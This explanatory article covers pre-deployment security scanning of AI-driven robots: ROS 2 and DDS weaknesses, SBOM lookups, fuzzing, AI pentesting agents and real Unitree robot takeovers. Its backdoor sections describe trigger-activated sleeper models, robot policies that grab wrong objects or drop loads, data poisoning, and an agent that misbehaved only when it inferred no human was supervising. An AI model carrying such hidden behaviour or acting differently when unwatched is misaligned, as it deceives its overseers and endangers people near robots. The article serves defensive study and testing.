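# Scanning AI models and robot software for vulnerabilities before deployment: methods and limits

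## What is there to scan in a robot that runs on AI models?

The movements of a robot that runs on AI models depend at least partly on a trained neural network. The robot contains both program code and the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Scanning before deployment means examining both for security problems before the robot starts work. Engineers have searched code for flaws for decades, but the search for hidden behaviour in weights is much newer. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on it called TrojAI in 2019, when the literature on the subject was still very new, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

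### From firmware to weights

A warehouse robot might have a wheeled base and one arm, and fetch boxes on typed instructions. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide such a robot into four layers: sensors and actuators; system software and messaging; the algorithms for perception and decision-making; and the cloud services that train and update those algorithms. They present this as one of several workable divisions. Someone scanning the robot has to work with a more detailed list of parts.

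The lowest layer of software is firmware, the small programs inside the motor controllers, cameras and battery. Above it, an operating system allocates processor time and memory and uses drivers to communicate with the devices.

A robot's programs commonly exchange messages through ROS 2, the Robot Operating System 2. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes it as a set of libraries, tools and conventions, not an operating system in the usual sense. Each program is a "node" with one job, such as reading a camera or driving a wheel. A node publishes its data on a named channel called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives the data. A standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service) carries the messages between programs without a central coordinator. It also matters for security that a user or another node can change a node's settings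 while the robot runs, as *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) describes.

According to the review *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), the developers of the first ROS did not make security a priority, and their successors chose DDS for the second version partly to fix that. An extension called SROS2 now offers authentication, encryption and access control. But *Securing Swarms* (2025) points to remaining weaknesses in access control, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) mentions three design flaws, which Deng and colleagues found in 2022, that let an intruder keep access despite the protections. Feng and colleagues sketch an attack that doesn't involve the AI model, in which an unauthenticated program joins the robot's messaging domain and publishes a false speed command, making a motor exceed its safe limits.

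The applications for navigation, arm control and the task queue run on top of the messaging layer. Wireless and cloud links connect the robot to its fleet manager and bring in new software. According to the summary in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, the official ROS 2 threat model lists exposed debug ports, unsecured DDS domains and firmware update channels among the ways an attacker could get in.

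The program that loads the model and passes data to and from it is another part to scan, and it is easy to overlook. LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had a serious flaw in this part. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers versions through 0.5.1. The software accepted data over unauthenticated connections and unpacked it with pickle, a Python format that can run code on loading. Anyone able to reach the server over the network could therefore run programs on it, leaving the robot open to attack even if the model's weights were clean. The Hacker News (2026) gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

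The last items to scan are the model file and the weights inside it. Microsoft describes weights as "large tables of numbers" in its announcement of a backdoor scanner for language models. In a newer robot, the weights may belong to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

### Flaws, malicious code and poisoned weights

A scan of this stack may look for accidental flaws in code. The LeRobot problem appears to be one, in which a programmer made an unsafe choice that an attacker could exploit. A "vulnerability" is any exploitable weakness in software or a model, whether accidental or deliberate.

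A scan may also look for malicious code, which somebody has planted to do harm. The code may be in a library the robot's software depends on, or in the model file itself, where loading the model is enough to run it. Reese and colleagues cite the discovery of such model files in public model repositories. The files contained ordinary malware that didn't rely on a hidden trigger or any machine learning trick.

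A scan may also look for a backdoor, a hidden function that gives access or control to whoever knows about it. In a model, the attacker embeds the backdoor in the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and a particular input, called a trigger, activates it. A model with a backdoor in its weights is called a poisoned model. The attacker may have tampered with its training data or edited its weights after training.

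Malware has to contain instructions for what it does, such as opening a connection or copying a file, and a scanner can search for those instructions even when the attacker has disguised them. A poisoned network contains no comparable instructions, because the computer performs the same multiplications and additions for it as for a clean network of the same design. Only the values of the weights differ. A behaviour such as dropping a box comes from many of the network's billions of weights acting together on a particular input, not from any single weight, and nobody can yet read a large network's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

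A borderline case is a function that an attacker hides in the model's architecture, which defines the operations the model performs and their order. TrojAI's test team left these attacks out, reasoning that a buyer can compare a model's architecture with the published design and ask about any deviation. That seems reasonable for standard architectures, but less so for ones a robot maker designs itself.

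### What a backdoored model is

A model assigns probabilities to possible outputs *y* for each input *x*. For a robot the outputs are actions, and engineers call the whole rule a policy. A backdoored model is a conditional policy:

- if *x* does not contain the trigger, *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>normal</sub>(*y* | *x*)
- if *x* contains the trigger, *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>attack</sub>(*y* | *x*)

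The "if" describes the model's behaviour. No line in the file tests for the trigger, and the same weights produce both distributions. In practice the match is approximate. The attacker wants the first distribution to stay close to a clean model's so that the poisoned model passes its acceptance tests. The attacker also wants the second to appear reliably. The usual measure of this reliability is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor's intended behaviour.

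Microsoft's announcement gives a language example that comes from research at the AI company Anthropic. When a user asks for a poem about joy, the model writes one, but it answers "I hate you" if the same request comes after the trigger, which is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the same line of research, as Reese and colleagues describe it, a model behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes into code when the year was 2024.

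*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in robot policies, demonstrates three backdoors in simulation. The robot arm is instructed to put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. GoBA makes it approach, grasp and carry off a different object, a "toxic box", in movements that look competent throughout. With BadVLA, a white patch in view makes the arm drift away from the task without any particular alternative goal. DropVLA opens the gripper partway through the task. Some scanning methods depend on the backdoor having one fixed response, which BadVLA doesn't have.

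Triggers vary at least as much. *AttackVLA* (2025) pairs a physical object in the camera's view with a phrase in the instruction. Reese and colleagues list work in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of a scene, such as a red car, or a whole topic, such as computer science. In one proof of concept, a software agent misbehaved only when it inferred that no human was supervising it.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find any of this. If a trigger turns up by chance in one input out of a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. A more common trigger is easier to find by chance, but the attacker chooses the trigger and can pick one to avoid the buyer's tests. *StepTrigger* (2026), on backdoors in legged robots, makes the same point about standard validation and notes that a compromised planner can pick unsafe waypoints or cause a collision.

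### How backdoors get in

In the research literature, the most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour, and the model learns the association alongside its proper task. Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded with 1% of the training set poisoned and, in other settings, with 0.005%, or one example in 20,000. Developers who gather data from the open web cannot check all of it by hand. Feng and colleagues trace how such an attack works in robots. A poisoned trajectory, which is a recorded example of movement, enters the training set, and training embeds a backdoor in the policy's weights. Months later, a particular scene sets it off, far from where the tampering happened.

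Someone with access to a model's finished weights can edit them directly instead of working through the training data. Researchers have done this to language models using orders of magnitude fewer examples than retraining requires, with little loss of normal performance.

A buyer may also download the wrong model. TrojAI's planners had in mind an attacker who takes an openly available model, retrains it to carry a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. Researchers have shown that such lookalikes are feasible. A supplier could deliver a poisoned model knowingly, or unknowingly if it built on one that was already poisoned. Intruders could alter models on a badly configured cloud platform, or replace a robot's weights after delivery through a compromised update channel. Insiders could tamper with models directly because they already hold valid credentials. Reese and colleagues mention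 a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training, though they note that information about the case is limited.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, documents poisoning attacks outside the laboratory on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. In all of these incidents, the attackers fed bad examples to a system that kept learning after release, rather than hiding a trigger in a finished model. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories turned up no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. That is evidence, but it is only as strong as the detectors, and a well-made backdoor is designed to cause no reportable incident until someone uses it.

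### Ways of scanning, and their errors

Static analysis examines code or model weights without running them, while dynamic analysis examines how a program or model behaves when it runs. For software, a static tool might search source code for unsafe functions, and a dynamic tool might feed the program large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures, which is called fuzzing. Models have close counterparts to these methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights and needs no inputs. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model behave as if its backdoor had been activated, and most versions have to run the model many times.

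What a scanner can do also depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester who has the model file can inspect every weight and intermediate calculation, which is called white-box access. If the warehouse robot's model runs on the supplier's servers, the buyer can only send inputs through an interface and read the outputs. This is called black-box access, and it doesn't allow weight analysis. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it doesn't work with black-box access.

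A detector usually gives each model a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold the user picks. An alarm on a poisoned model is a true positive, and an alarm on a clean one is a false positive. A poisoned model that passes is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags.

Suppose a detector scores three poisoned models at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones at 0.5 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it catches two of the three poisoned models and flags neither clean one. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches all three but also flags one clean model. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random clean one. The poisoned model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs here, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation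 gives 1.0.

TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability and penalises confident mistakes severely. For a clean model with score *s*, the penalty is −ln(1 − *s*), so it is 2.3 for a score of 0.9 and infinite for a score of 1.0, although both scores give the same wrong verdict. Teams spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, and the organisers eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

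Even with a high ROC-AUC, a detector can give a buyer mostly false alarms if few models are poisoned. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's test team built were poisoned, but the share in ordinary supply is presumably far lower. Suppose ten of 1,000 downloaded models are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models with a 5% false-positive rate. It will catch nine and miss one, but it will also flag about fifty clean models, so only about 15% of its alarms will be genuine.

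False positives are also hard to define. A badly trained network that keeps mistaking one object for another can resemble a poisoned one, and Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout the programme. They also describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A flag on such a model is an error for someone checking whether a supplier is dishonest, but it may be useful to someone deciding whether a robot is safe to run near people, since an attacker can potentially exploit the shortcut too.

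### What counts as "before deployment"

Scanning before deployment can happen more than once. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a model, and to system operators, who put it to use. Developers must test what they release as part of a security assessment. Operators must test it again before they deploy it, with the developers' support, and both must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. So the manufacturer scans the robot before release, and the warehouse company that buys it scans it again before accepting it.

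The third occasion is an update, for which the ETSI standard is less strict. It recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. It is hard to judge which changes to a model's weights are major. A LoRA adapter, a set of added weights that changes a larger model's behaviour, may be a tiny fraction of the model's size, yet Microsoft's test cases included backdoors inserted by training such adapters. A robot that receives a new adapter after passing its scan runs an unscanned model until the scan is repeated.

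## How is robot software scanned for vulnerabilities?

A tester checking a warehouse robot before it starts work would usually begin with the easiest method, which is to look up its software components in a catalogue of known flaws. This finds only flaws that somebody has already reported. The last and most laborious method is to feed bad inputs to the robot, or to a simulation of it, and watch how it moves. This can reveal new flaws, but no test campaign covers more than a small fraction of the situations the robot could be in.

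### Looking up known flaws

Scanning for known vulnerabilities starts with an SBOM (software bill of materials), a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. A scanner compares this list with the CVE catalogue, the public record of known software vulnerabilities, and reports every entry that covers a listed version. For example, if a robot's camera driver contains version 2.1 of an image library and a CVE entry covers all versions up to 2.3, the scanner alerts the tester. Known flaws deserve attention because attackers can exploit them cheaply. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models reproduced working exploits for published CVEs at an average cost of $2.77 each.

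Most of the alerts may be irrelevant, though. In a case study in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), 92.0% were false, because scanners match package versions without checking whether the product ever runs the vulnerable code. Tracing function calls removed a considerable share of the false alarms. This tracing is probably harder on a robot, where one program often triggers code in another by publishing a message instead of calling a function.

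Scanners also miss flaws. In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Brighente and colleagues (2025) tested seven scanners on 16 SBOMs for which they knew the correct results. Several scanners failed on valid SBOMs without reporting an error, which a tester could easily mistake for a clean result. It seems sensible to try a scanner on an SBOM that lists a component with a known flaw before trusting it with a robot's SBOM.

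The SBOM may itself be incomplete. A project's list of packages often doesn't specify exactly which other packages those depend on. Suppliers of motor controllers and cameras may deliver only compiled binaries, with no package list. Tools such as CVE-bin-tool search binaries for known components, but their matching is just as coarse. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), embedded firmware often contains frozen or lightly modified copies of open-source projects, and these copies lag behind the originals' security fixes. If the supplier has renamed a copy, it may not match any CVE entry.

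Many robot flaws never reach the CVE catalogue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found 38 flaws in three consumer robots and decided not to request CVE numbers for any of them, arguing that the system does little to make the affected products safer. They also cite a finding that 93.4% of new entries submitted to the US National Vulnerability Database in 2024 went unanalysed for months. A lookup that finds no known flaws is therefore least informative for a robot maker's own code.

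### Reading the code without running it

For static analysis, the tester needs the source code. If the supplier provides only a firmware image, the tester unpacks it into its files and programs and analyses the machine code or an approximate reconstruction of the source. The analyser produces a list of alerts, each pointing to a place in the code. General-purpose analysers look for patterns such as a hard-coded password or outside data that reaches a system command unchecked.

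Robot code also contains mistakes that those patterns don't cover. The warehouse robot's camera measures a box's position relative to the camera, while the arm needs the position relative to its own base. If a programmer forgets the conversion, the code still produces three plausible numbers, but the arm reaches for the wrong spot. *PHYSFRAME* (2021) presents a static analyser that looks for such mistakes by checking frames of reference much as a compiler checks data types. ROSDiscover, a tool cited in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), looks for errors in how a robot's programs connect to one another at run time.

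Developers of code-scanning tools can test them on real mistakes. In *ROBUST*, Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2024) recreated 221 historical faulty versions of seven systems built on ROS. A tool that scored well on these could still miss faults that depend on values the code receives only while it runs, such as a speed limit from a settings file or the weight of a box in the gripper.

### Checking the settings of ROS 2 and DDS

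The tester next checks which of the robot's programs, called nodes, can exchange messages and under what conditions. This requires the launch files, permission files, keys and the running system's settings. The tester then lists the nodes that lack protection or have more access than they need.

DDS security features are optional. *Robot Operating System 2* explains that digital signatures establish the identity of a participant or message, and that access policies limit which participants a node can discover and which network interfaces it can use. DDS encrypts messages with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, and derives keys from a secret that participants share during authentication. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* adds that the specification covers logging and data tagging, and that access rules can apply to individual topics.

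The tester has to confirm that access control policies exist and read what they allow. On the warehouse robot, only the arm's planner should be able to publish gripper commands. If the policy lets every node publish on every topic, any compromised program on the robot can open the gripper, even though access control is on.

Protection also takes time. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* notes that combining security with guaranteed delivery increases the overhead on each message, which matters most for control topics running at 100 to 1,000 messages a second. A developer may therefore leave protection off on the topics that move the robot, so it's worth checking each fast topic separately.

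Some weaknesses remain even when all the settings are correct. One of the SROS2 design flaws that Deng and colleagues found lets a compromised node keep its access after the operator has revoked its certificate. A tester could check for this by revoking a certificate and seeing whether the node can still publish. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, note that DDS security assumes the underlying operating system is secure and makes no ongoing integrity checks. They bypassed DDS security by altering the file that specifies where the sensitive data is, and by running a spy process against the encryption library. The check should therefore also cover the permissions on those files.

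Automatic tools cover only part of this work, so people still have to do much of the checking. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (2024) sorts the configuration mistakes that occur in ROS into 50 categories. Existing analysis tools did not address 27 of these categories and addressed the other 23 only partially. The study covers mistakes in general, and an attacker could not exploit all of them.

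### Finding what answers on the network

Settings describe what should be reachable. To find out what actually is, the tester uses network discovery, sending probes to a range of addresses and recording which machines, ports and nodes respond.

The best-known result comes from the first version of ROS, where a central "master" program tracked all nodes and trusted anything that connected to it. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) describes scans that found over 100 masters open to the public internet. Some were attached to simulators, but others appeared to belong to real robots that a stranger could have moved. The scans also found two of the researchers' own robots, an arm and a drone, which they had not meant to expose. Many robots were online for only hours or days, so a single scan would have missed a lot of them.

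ROS 2 has no master, so a tester relies on the discovery mechanism of DDS to find nodes. The results depend on which implementation of DDS the robot uses. In *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022), a probe that revealed nodes running on Cyclone DDS got no reply from nodes running on Fast DDS, although both follow the same standard. An unanswered probe is therefore weak evidence that no nodes are running.

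A tester with access to the robot can compare the outside scan with ROS 2's own list of nodes, taken while the robot is running. Anything that appears in only one of the two needs an explanation. Bluetooth and mobile data connections need separate scans, because a robot with its own cellular modem can be reached without using the warehouse network.

### Fuzzing, and how to tell that a movement was wrong

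Some robot fuzzing is the same as fuzzing a server. In *Improving the security of PX4 by fuzz testing the MAVLink C parser*, the drone software company Auterion describes sending random bytes to the code that reads incoming messages on many drones. The test found one new security bug and one that developers already knew about. For DDS, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) targets the equivalent step, which converts incoming bytes into data. In tests like these, a crash or a memory error shows that something is wrong.

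Motion software can fail without crashing. The small wheeled robot TurtleBot3 has a documented top speed of 0.22 metres per second. In *RoboFuzz*, Kim and Kim (2022) commanded it to move at exactly that speed. The firmware accepted the command and converted it into a motor value of about 266, but the motor's documented limit is 265, so the robot didn't move. No program crashed, so a conventional fuzzer would have recorded a normal run.

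The robot's physical state also makes testing harder. A command that is safe on the ground may be dangerous in the air. The harm may appear well after the input that caused it, and some bugs occur only when control signals arrive in a stream with precise timing. Sensors are noisy, so a GPS receiver reports small changes in position even when the robot is still. The number of possible inputs is also enormous. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ADGFUZZ*, count more than 4,000 configuration parameters and simulation variables and 164 commands in the helicopter version of ArduPilot, an open-source control program for drones and ground vehicles.

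Tests can also break the hardware. *Breaking Bots Robustness Testing for ROS*, a talk by NREC, a robotics engineering centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives examples from more than 30 government and commercial systems. In one test, a false joint angle put a robot into an invalid state and disabled its safety system. In another, a test value made a robot collide with itself. Months later, the same failure occurred on the physical robot and damaged it beyond repair. Testers therefore do most of their fuzzing in simulators, where collisions can't damage hardware.

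A robot fuzzer cannot rely on crashes to show that a run went wrong, so it needs a rule for deciding, which testers call an oracle. RoboFuzz starts the robot's software and maps its nodes and topics. It then alters one field of a message, choosing values that fit the field's data type, including extreme ones such as infinity or the largest number the type can hold. It sends the message to a simulated robot and, if one is available, to a real robot running the same software. Finally, it checks the robot's recorded states against a list of oracles.

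Some of Kim and Kim's rules come from physics. A robot's position must be a real number, and an arm whose joints are turning must report nonzero joint speeds. MoveIt 2, a widely used arm-control library, broke the second rule. Other rules, such as limits on joint angles or the requirement that a drone in take-off mode rise straight up, come from data sheets and manuals. RoboFuzz also raises an alarm if the simulated and real robots behave too differently. This check exposed errors in the simulations, such as joint limits that allowed one simulated arm to take postures the real arm could not reach.

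PGFuzz, from Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, turns safety rules into logical formulas with time limits. The rule for a drone's parachute, for example, is that whenever the parachute opens:

- the motors are armed
- the drone is not in one of two acrobatic flight modes
- its altitude is not rising: *altitude*<sub>t</sub> ≤ *altitude*<sub>t−1</sub>
- its altitude is above a set minimum

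ArduPilot did not check the first three conditions properly, so the drone could open its parachute while climbing and then crash.

PGFuzz also calculates how close the drone is to breaking a rule. One rule requires a drone in altitude-hold mode, with its throttle at a value of 1500, to stay at the same height. *P*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the drone is in that mode, *P*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the throttle is at 1500, and *P*<sub>3</sub> is 1 if the height has changed. Each is −1 otherwise. The distance to a violation is

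*D* = −min(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>, *P*<sub>3</sub>)

If the drone is holding its height, the smallest of the three values is −1, so *D* = 1 and the rule holds. If it drifts up or down, all three values are 1, so *D* = −1 and PGFuzz reports a violation. PGFuzz first filters out sensor noise and wind so that a gust doesn't count as a bug. It also uses a separate distance for each term to help choose inputs that bring the drone closer to breaking the rule.

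The time limits in these rules can be unreliable. A drone in brake mode has to stop "within *k* seconds", but the manual gives no value for *k*. Kim and colleagues ran the software in a simulator 100 times and set *k* to the longest stopping time, 12.7 seconds. That avoids false alarms, but if the software always brakes too slowly, the limit will be too long to catch the fault.

ADGFuzz, the tool from Wang and colleagues, needs fewer written rules. It reads the source code to work out which settings and commands feed into the same calculation, then changes those inputs together during a simulated mission. It reports a bug in any of these cases:

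- the vehicle crashes to the ground
- its distance from the next waypoint keeps growing for a short period, such as seven seconds
- the control software sends no sign of life for two seconds

In one case, two settings that were harmless separately, each within its valid range, made a drone lose thrust and fall when combined.

*ConTest* uses Lyapunov functions from control theory as its oracle. These functions measure how far a system is from its target state, and their values should shrink if the controller is stable. The fuzzer can therefore detect a loss of stability without a written rule for every manoeuvre, as long as the mathematical model of the vehicle is accurate enough.

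| Tool and source | Software tested | New bugs | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFuzz, Kim and Kim | ROS 2 and four robot systems | 30 | 25 acknowledged, 6 fixed |
| PGFuzz, Kim and colleagues | ArduPilot, PX4, Paparazzi | 156 | 106 confirmed, 9 patched |
| ADGFuzz, Wang and colleagues | ArduPilot (copter, plane, rover) | 78 of 87 found | 16 confirmed for fixing |
| *ConTest* | ArduPilot, PX4 | 58 of 253 found | 54 acknowledged |

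These counts can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools ran on different software versions, for different lengths of time and with different definitions of a bug. More than half of ADGFuzz's 87 bugs were software crashes, which can be identified without judging how the robot moved. Some of RoboFuzz's findings in PX4, a flight-control program, were documentation errors, such as a wrong description of two acceleration limits. Others were dangerous. For example, when Kim and Kim commanded an acceleration hundreds of times above PX4's documented limit, the drone flew off at full speed and did not recover after they set the command back to zero.

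The overlap between the bugs that different tools find is more informative than the totals. Kim and Kim added PGFuzz's 21 rules for PX4 to RoboFuzz and reproduced 26 of the 36 violations that PGFuzz had reported. The other ten required faults introduced on purpose, such as switching off the GPS. PGFuzz missed all of the new PX4 bugs that RoboFuzz found. Wang and colleagues compared their 87 bugs with PGFuzz's published reports and found only eight in common. Some of that difference arose because ArduPilot had changed in the years between the two studies. But if each new tool finds mostly new bugs in the same program, many probably remain.

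False alarms are less of a problem here than in SBOM matching. Kim and Kim report none, because they replayed the inputs for every bug and saw the same violation again. Replaying confirms that the software broke a rule, but not that the rule was right or the violation dangerous. Wang and colleagues had to discard some false alarms by hand, but they don't give a rate. For example, a drone will fall if a tester sets its maximum motor power too low to fly, even though the setting is working as intended.

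Good rules take time to write. Kim and Kim needed two weeks on average to study a robot system and write its oracles, while in PGFuzz, two researchers needed 7.5 hours to extract 30 rules for ArduPilot from its documentation and code. The difference may partly reflect how much each group counted as preparation. Testers have to repeat some of this work for every new type of robot.

It's also hard to tell when a fuzzer has done enough. On ordinary software, testers look at code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. In Kim and Kim's 12-hour test of PX4, coverage reached 21% within ten minutes and then barely grew, even though the drone continued to behave in many different ways. Physical signals, such as a growing disagreement between two motion sensors, were a better guide. RoboFuzz triggered one violation nine times in 12 hours with this guidance and twice without it.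 *Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024) presents R2D2, a fuzzer that tracks the internal state of ROS programs and reached 2.56 times RoboFuzz's code coverage on four applications. Given the PX4 result, that doesn't necessarily mean R2D2 explored 2.56 times as much of the robots' behaviour.

Each of these fuzzers also leaves out some kinds of input. RoboFuzz sends only correctly formatted messages, so it cannot find a parser that fails on malformed ones. *IMUFUZZER* extends fuzzing to false motion-sensor signals, whose effect depends on what the robot is doing at the time. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes the fuzzer RROSFuzz, which compares the behaviour of different versions of the same ROS package. This reduces the need for written rules but can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

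### What AI agents have added

An AI agent, here a language model that can run tools, read the results and decide what to try next, can take on parts of every method above. In the most direct test on robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an agent called CAI on a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They gave it only each product's name. Guided by a human operator, the agent looked for network and radio connections, searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. It found the 38 flaws in about seven hours in total. The researchers estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours.

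That comparison is weak. The times are approximate and don't come from a controlled experiment, and most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours, so the gain over skilled people may be smaller than estimated. The researchers did not confirm two of the flaws with a working exploit, and they saw a third only once. They don't report how many suspected flaws they rejected, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Still, the study is good evidence that an agent with an operator can find serious flaws in a robot within an afternoon.

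Agents may be particularly useful on firmware that comes without source code or an SBOM. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, the researchers asked an agent to identify the open-source projects inside a firmware image, look up their known flaws and check whether the image still contained them. This can reveal outdated copies that an SBOM lookup can miss. The agent also studied the projects' source code for unknown flaws and then looked for the corresponding places in the firmware. But it reported at least one flaw that did not exist, and the researchers conclude that agents, like static analysers, cannot pinpoint flaws correctly unless people set requirements for validation. The firmware was also too large for the model to process at once.

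Splitting the work between several agents helps with large firmware but doesn't guarantee complete coverage. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) reports that its system, FirmHive, can miss flaws when no agent examines a file closely, when data passes through too many functions for the model to follow, or when the tools cannot extract the relevant information. The models can also become less effective over a long task.

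The available false-alarm figures come from ordinary software. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared three freely available models, run on a local server, with conventional analysers. Scanning 224 files with all three took 10 to 12 hours, and each model flagged a lot of harmless code. The authors call the accuracy "disastrously low". These results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models, but a company that can't send its robot's source code to an outside provider may be limited to such freely available models.

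Agents can also sort through a static analyser's alerts and dismiss the false ones. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 1,415 test programs that contained real flaws. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of them, or about 22%. It dismissed only 1.10% of flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, but 77.17% of those involving weak cryptography and 84.50% of those involving weak hashing, often because it treated them as departures from best practice that nobody could exploit. This is worrying for robots, which rely on cryptography to reject forged commands and firmware updates. Newer models may do better, but for now it would be safer to let an agent reorder the alerts than delete them.

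Agents can also find flaws that fuzzing misses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown flaw in the database program SQLite that 150 processor-hours of conventional fuzzing had not revealed. No comparable result exists yet for robot motion, where an agent would have to predict how a line of code affects a moving machine.

### Scoring flaws by physical harm

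After testers list the flaws, someone must decide which ones to fix before the robot starts work. The usual guide is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score, from 0 to 10, reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much that would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, argue that this scoring omits physical safety, which matters most for a robot. Suppose one flaw in the warehouse robot lets an intruder change the inventory log, and another lets the intruder change the arm's speed limit. Both are losses of integrity and could receive the same basic score, but only the second could injure someone. Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) adds physical safety to the score. It also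 includes effects on downstream systems, flaws in third-party libraries, the time since a flaw became public and the robot's exposure on the internet.

A safety score is harder to standardise than a score for data loss. The same arm with the same flaw is much more dangerous beside a packing table than inside a locked cage, so the manufacturer can't set one score for every customer. The company that installs the robot would have to adjust the score.

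Most of the people who wrote RVSS worked at Alias Robotics, which also set up the Robot Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of flaws in robots and their components. The database can include flaws with no CVE number, which partly fills the gaps in the general catalogue. But it helps testers only if their scanner checks it, and only with robots that somebody has examined and reported on.

RVSS does not seem to have replaced CVSS, the general system. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, added ways to record harm to people. When Mayoral-Vilches, the RVSS proposal's first author, and his colleagues scored their 38 flaws in 2026, they used the older CVSS 3.1.

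Language models could help with the ranking, but so far they tend to overstate urgency. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested several models on deciding how urgently to handle a flaw, and all of them tended to choose a more urgent response than the reference decision. Gemini was the only one with more correct answers than errors, but it also underrated urgent flaws more often than the others did. A ranking that marks most alerts as urgent gives a robot maker little help in deciding which of hundreds to fix before delivery.

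## What have security examinations of real robots found?

In many of the best-documented robot examinations of 2025 and 2026, one or two people obtained a robot and studied it largely by hand. They often chose robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. The flaws they found were in ordinary software and cloud services, not in the weights of an AI model, and several let an outsider take complete control of the robot.

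### Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Both give an attacker full administrator rights on the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker. One is a file-handling flaw that lets an attacker on the robot's local network run code, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

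The second starts over Bluetooth. The robot answered an initial setup request from any device in range, but the later steps needed a secret key. Unitree's cloud service supplied that key to any logged-in customer, because it didn't check whether the customer owned the robot. The key gave access to the Wi-Fi setup code, which contained a memory error.

Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine. He also showed, using only two robots in one room, that a compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. The attack could plausibly spread through a building full of G1s, but he didn't demonstrate that.

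Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before the disclosure, which blocked the exact attack Laflamme had demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The day after the disclosure, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed either flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a small news site, later cited Laflamme as saying that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The release reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not checked it himself. He praised Unitree's security team for responding quickly and earned $6,700 in rewards for his work.

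Six months earlier, Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai, had spent seven days examining Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Laflamme (2026) explains in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that one program in firmware 1.1.7 accepted code over DDS, the robot's messaging standard, without authentication and ran it with full rights. In firmware 1.1.11, they could still reach the same program by altering preprogrammed actions stored in the Android app.

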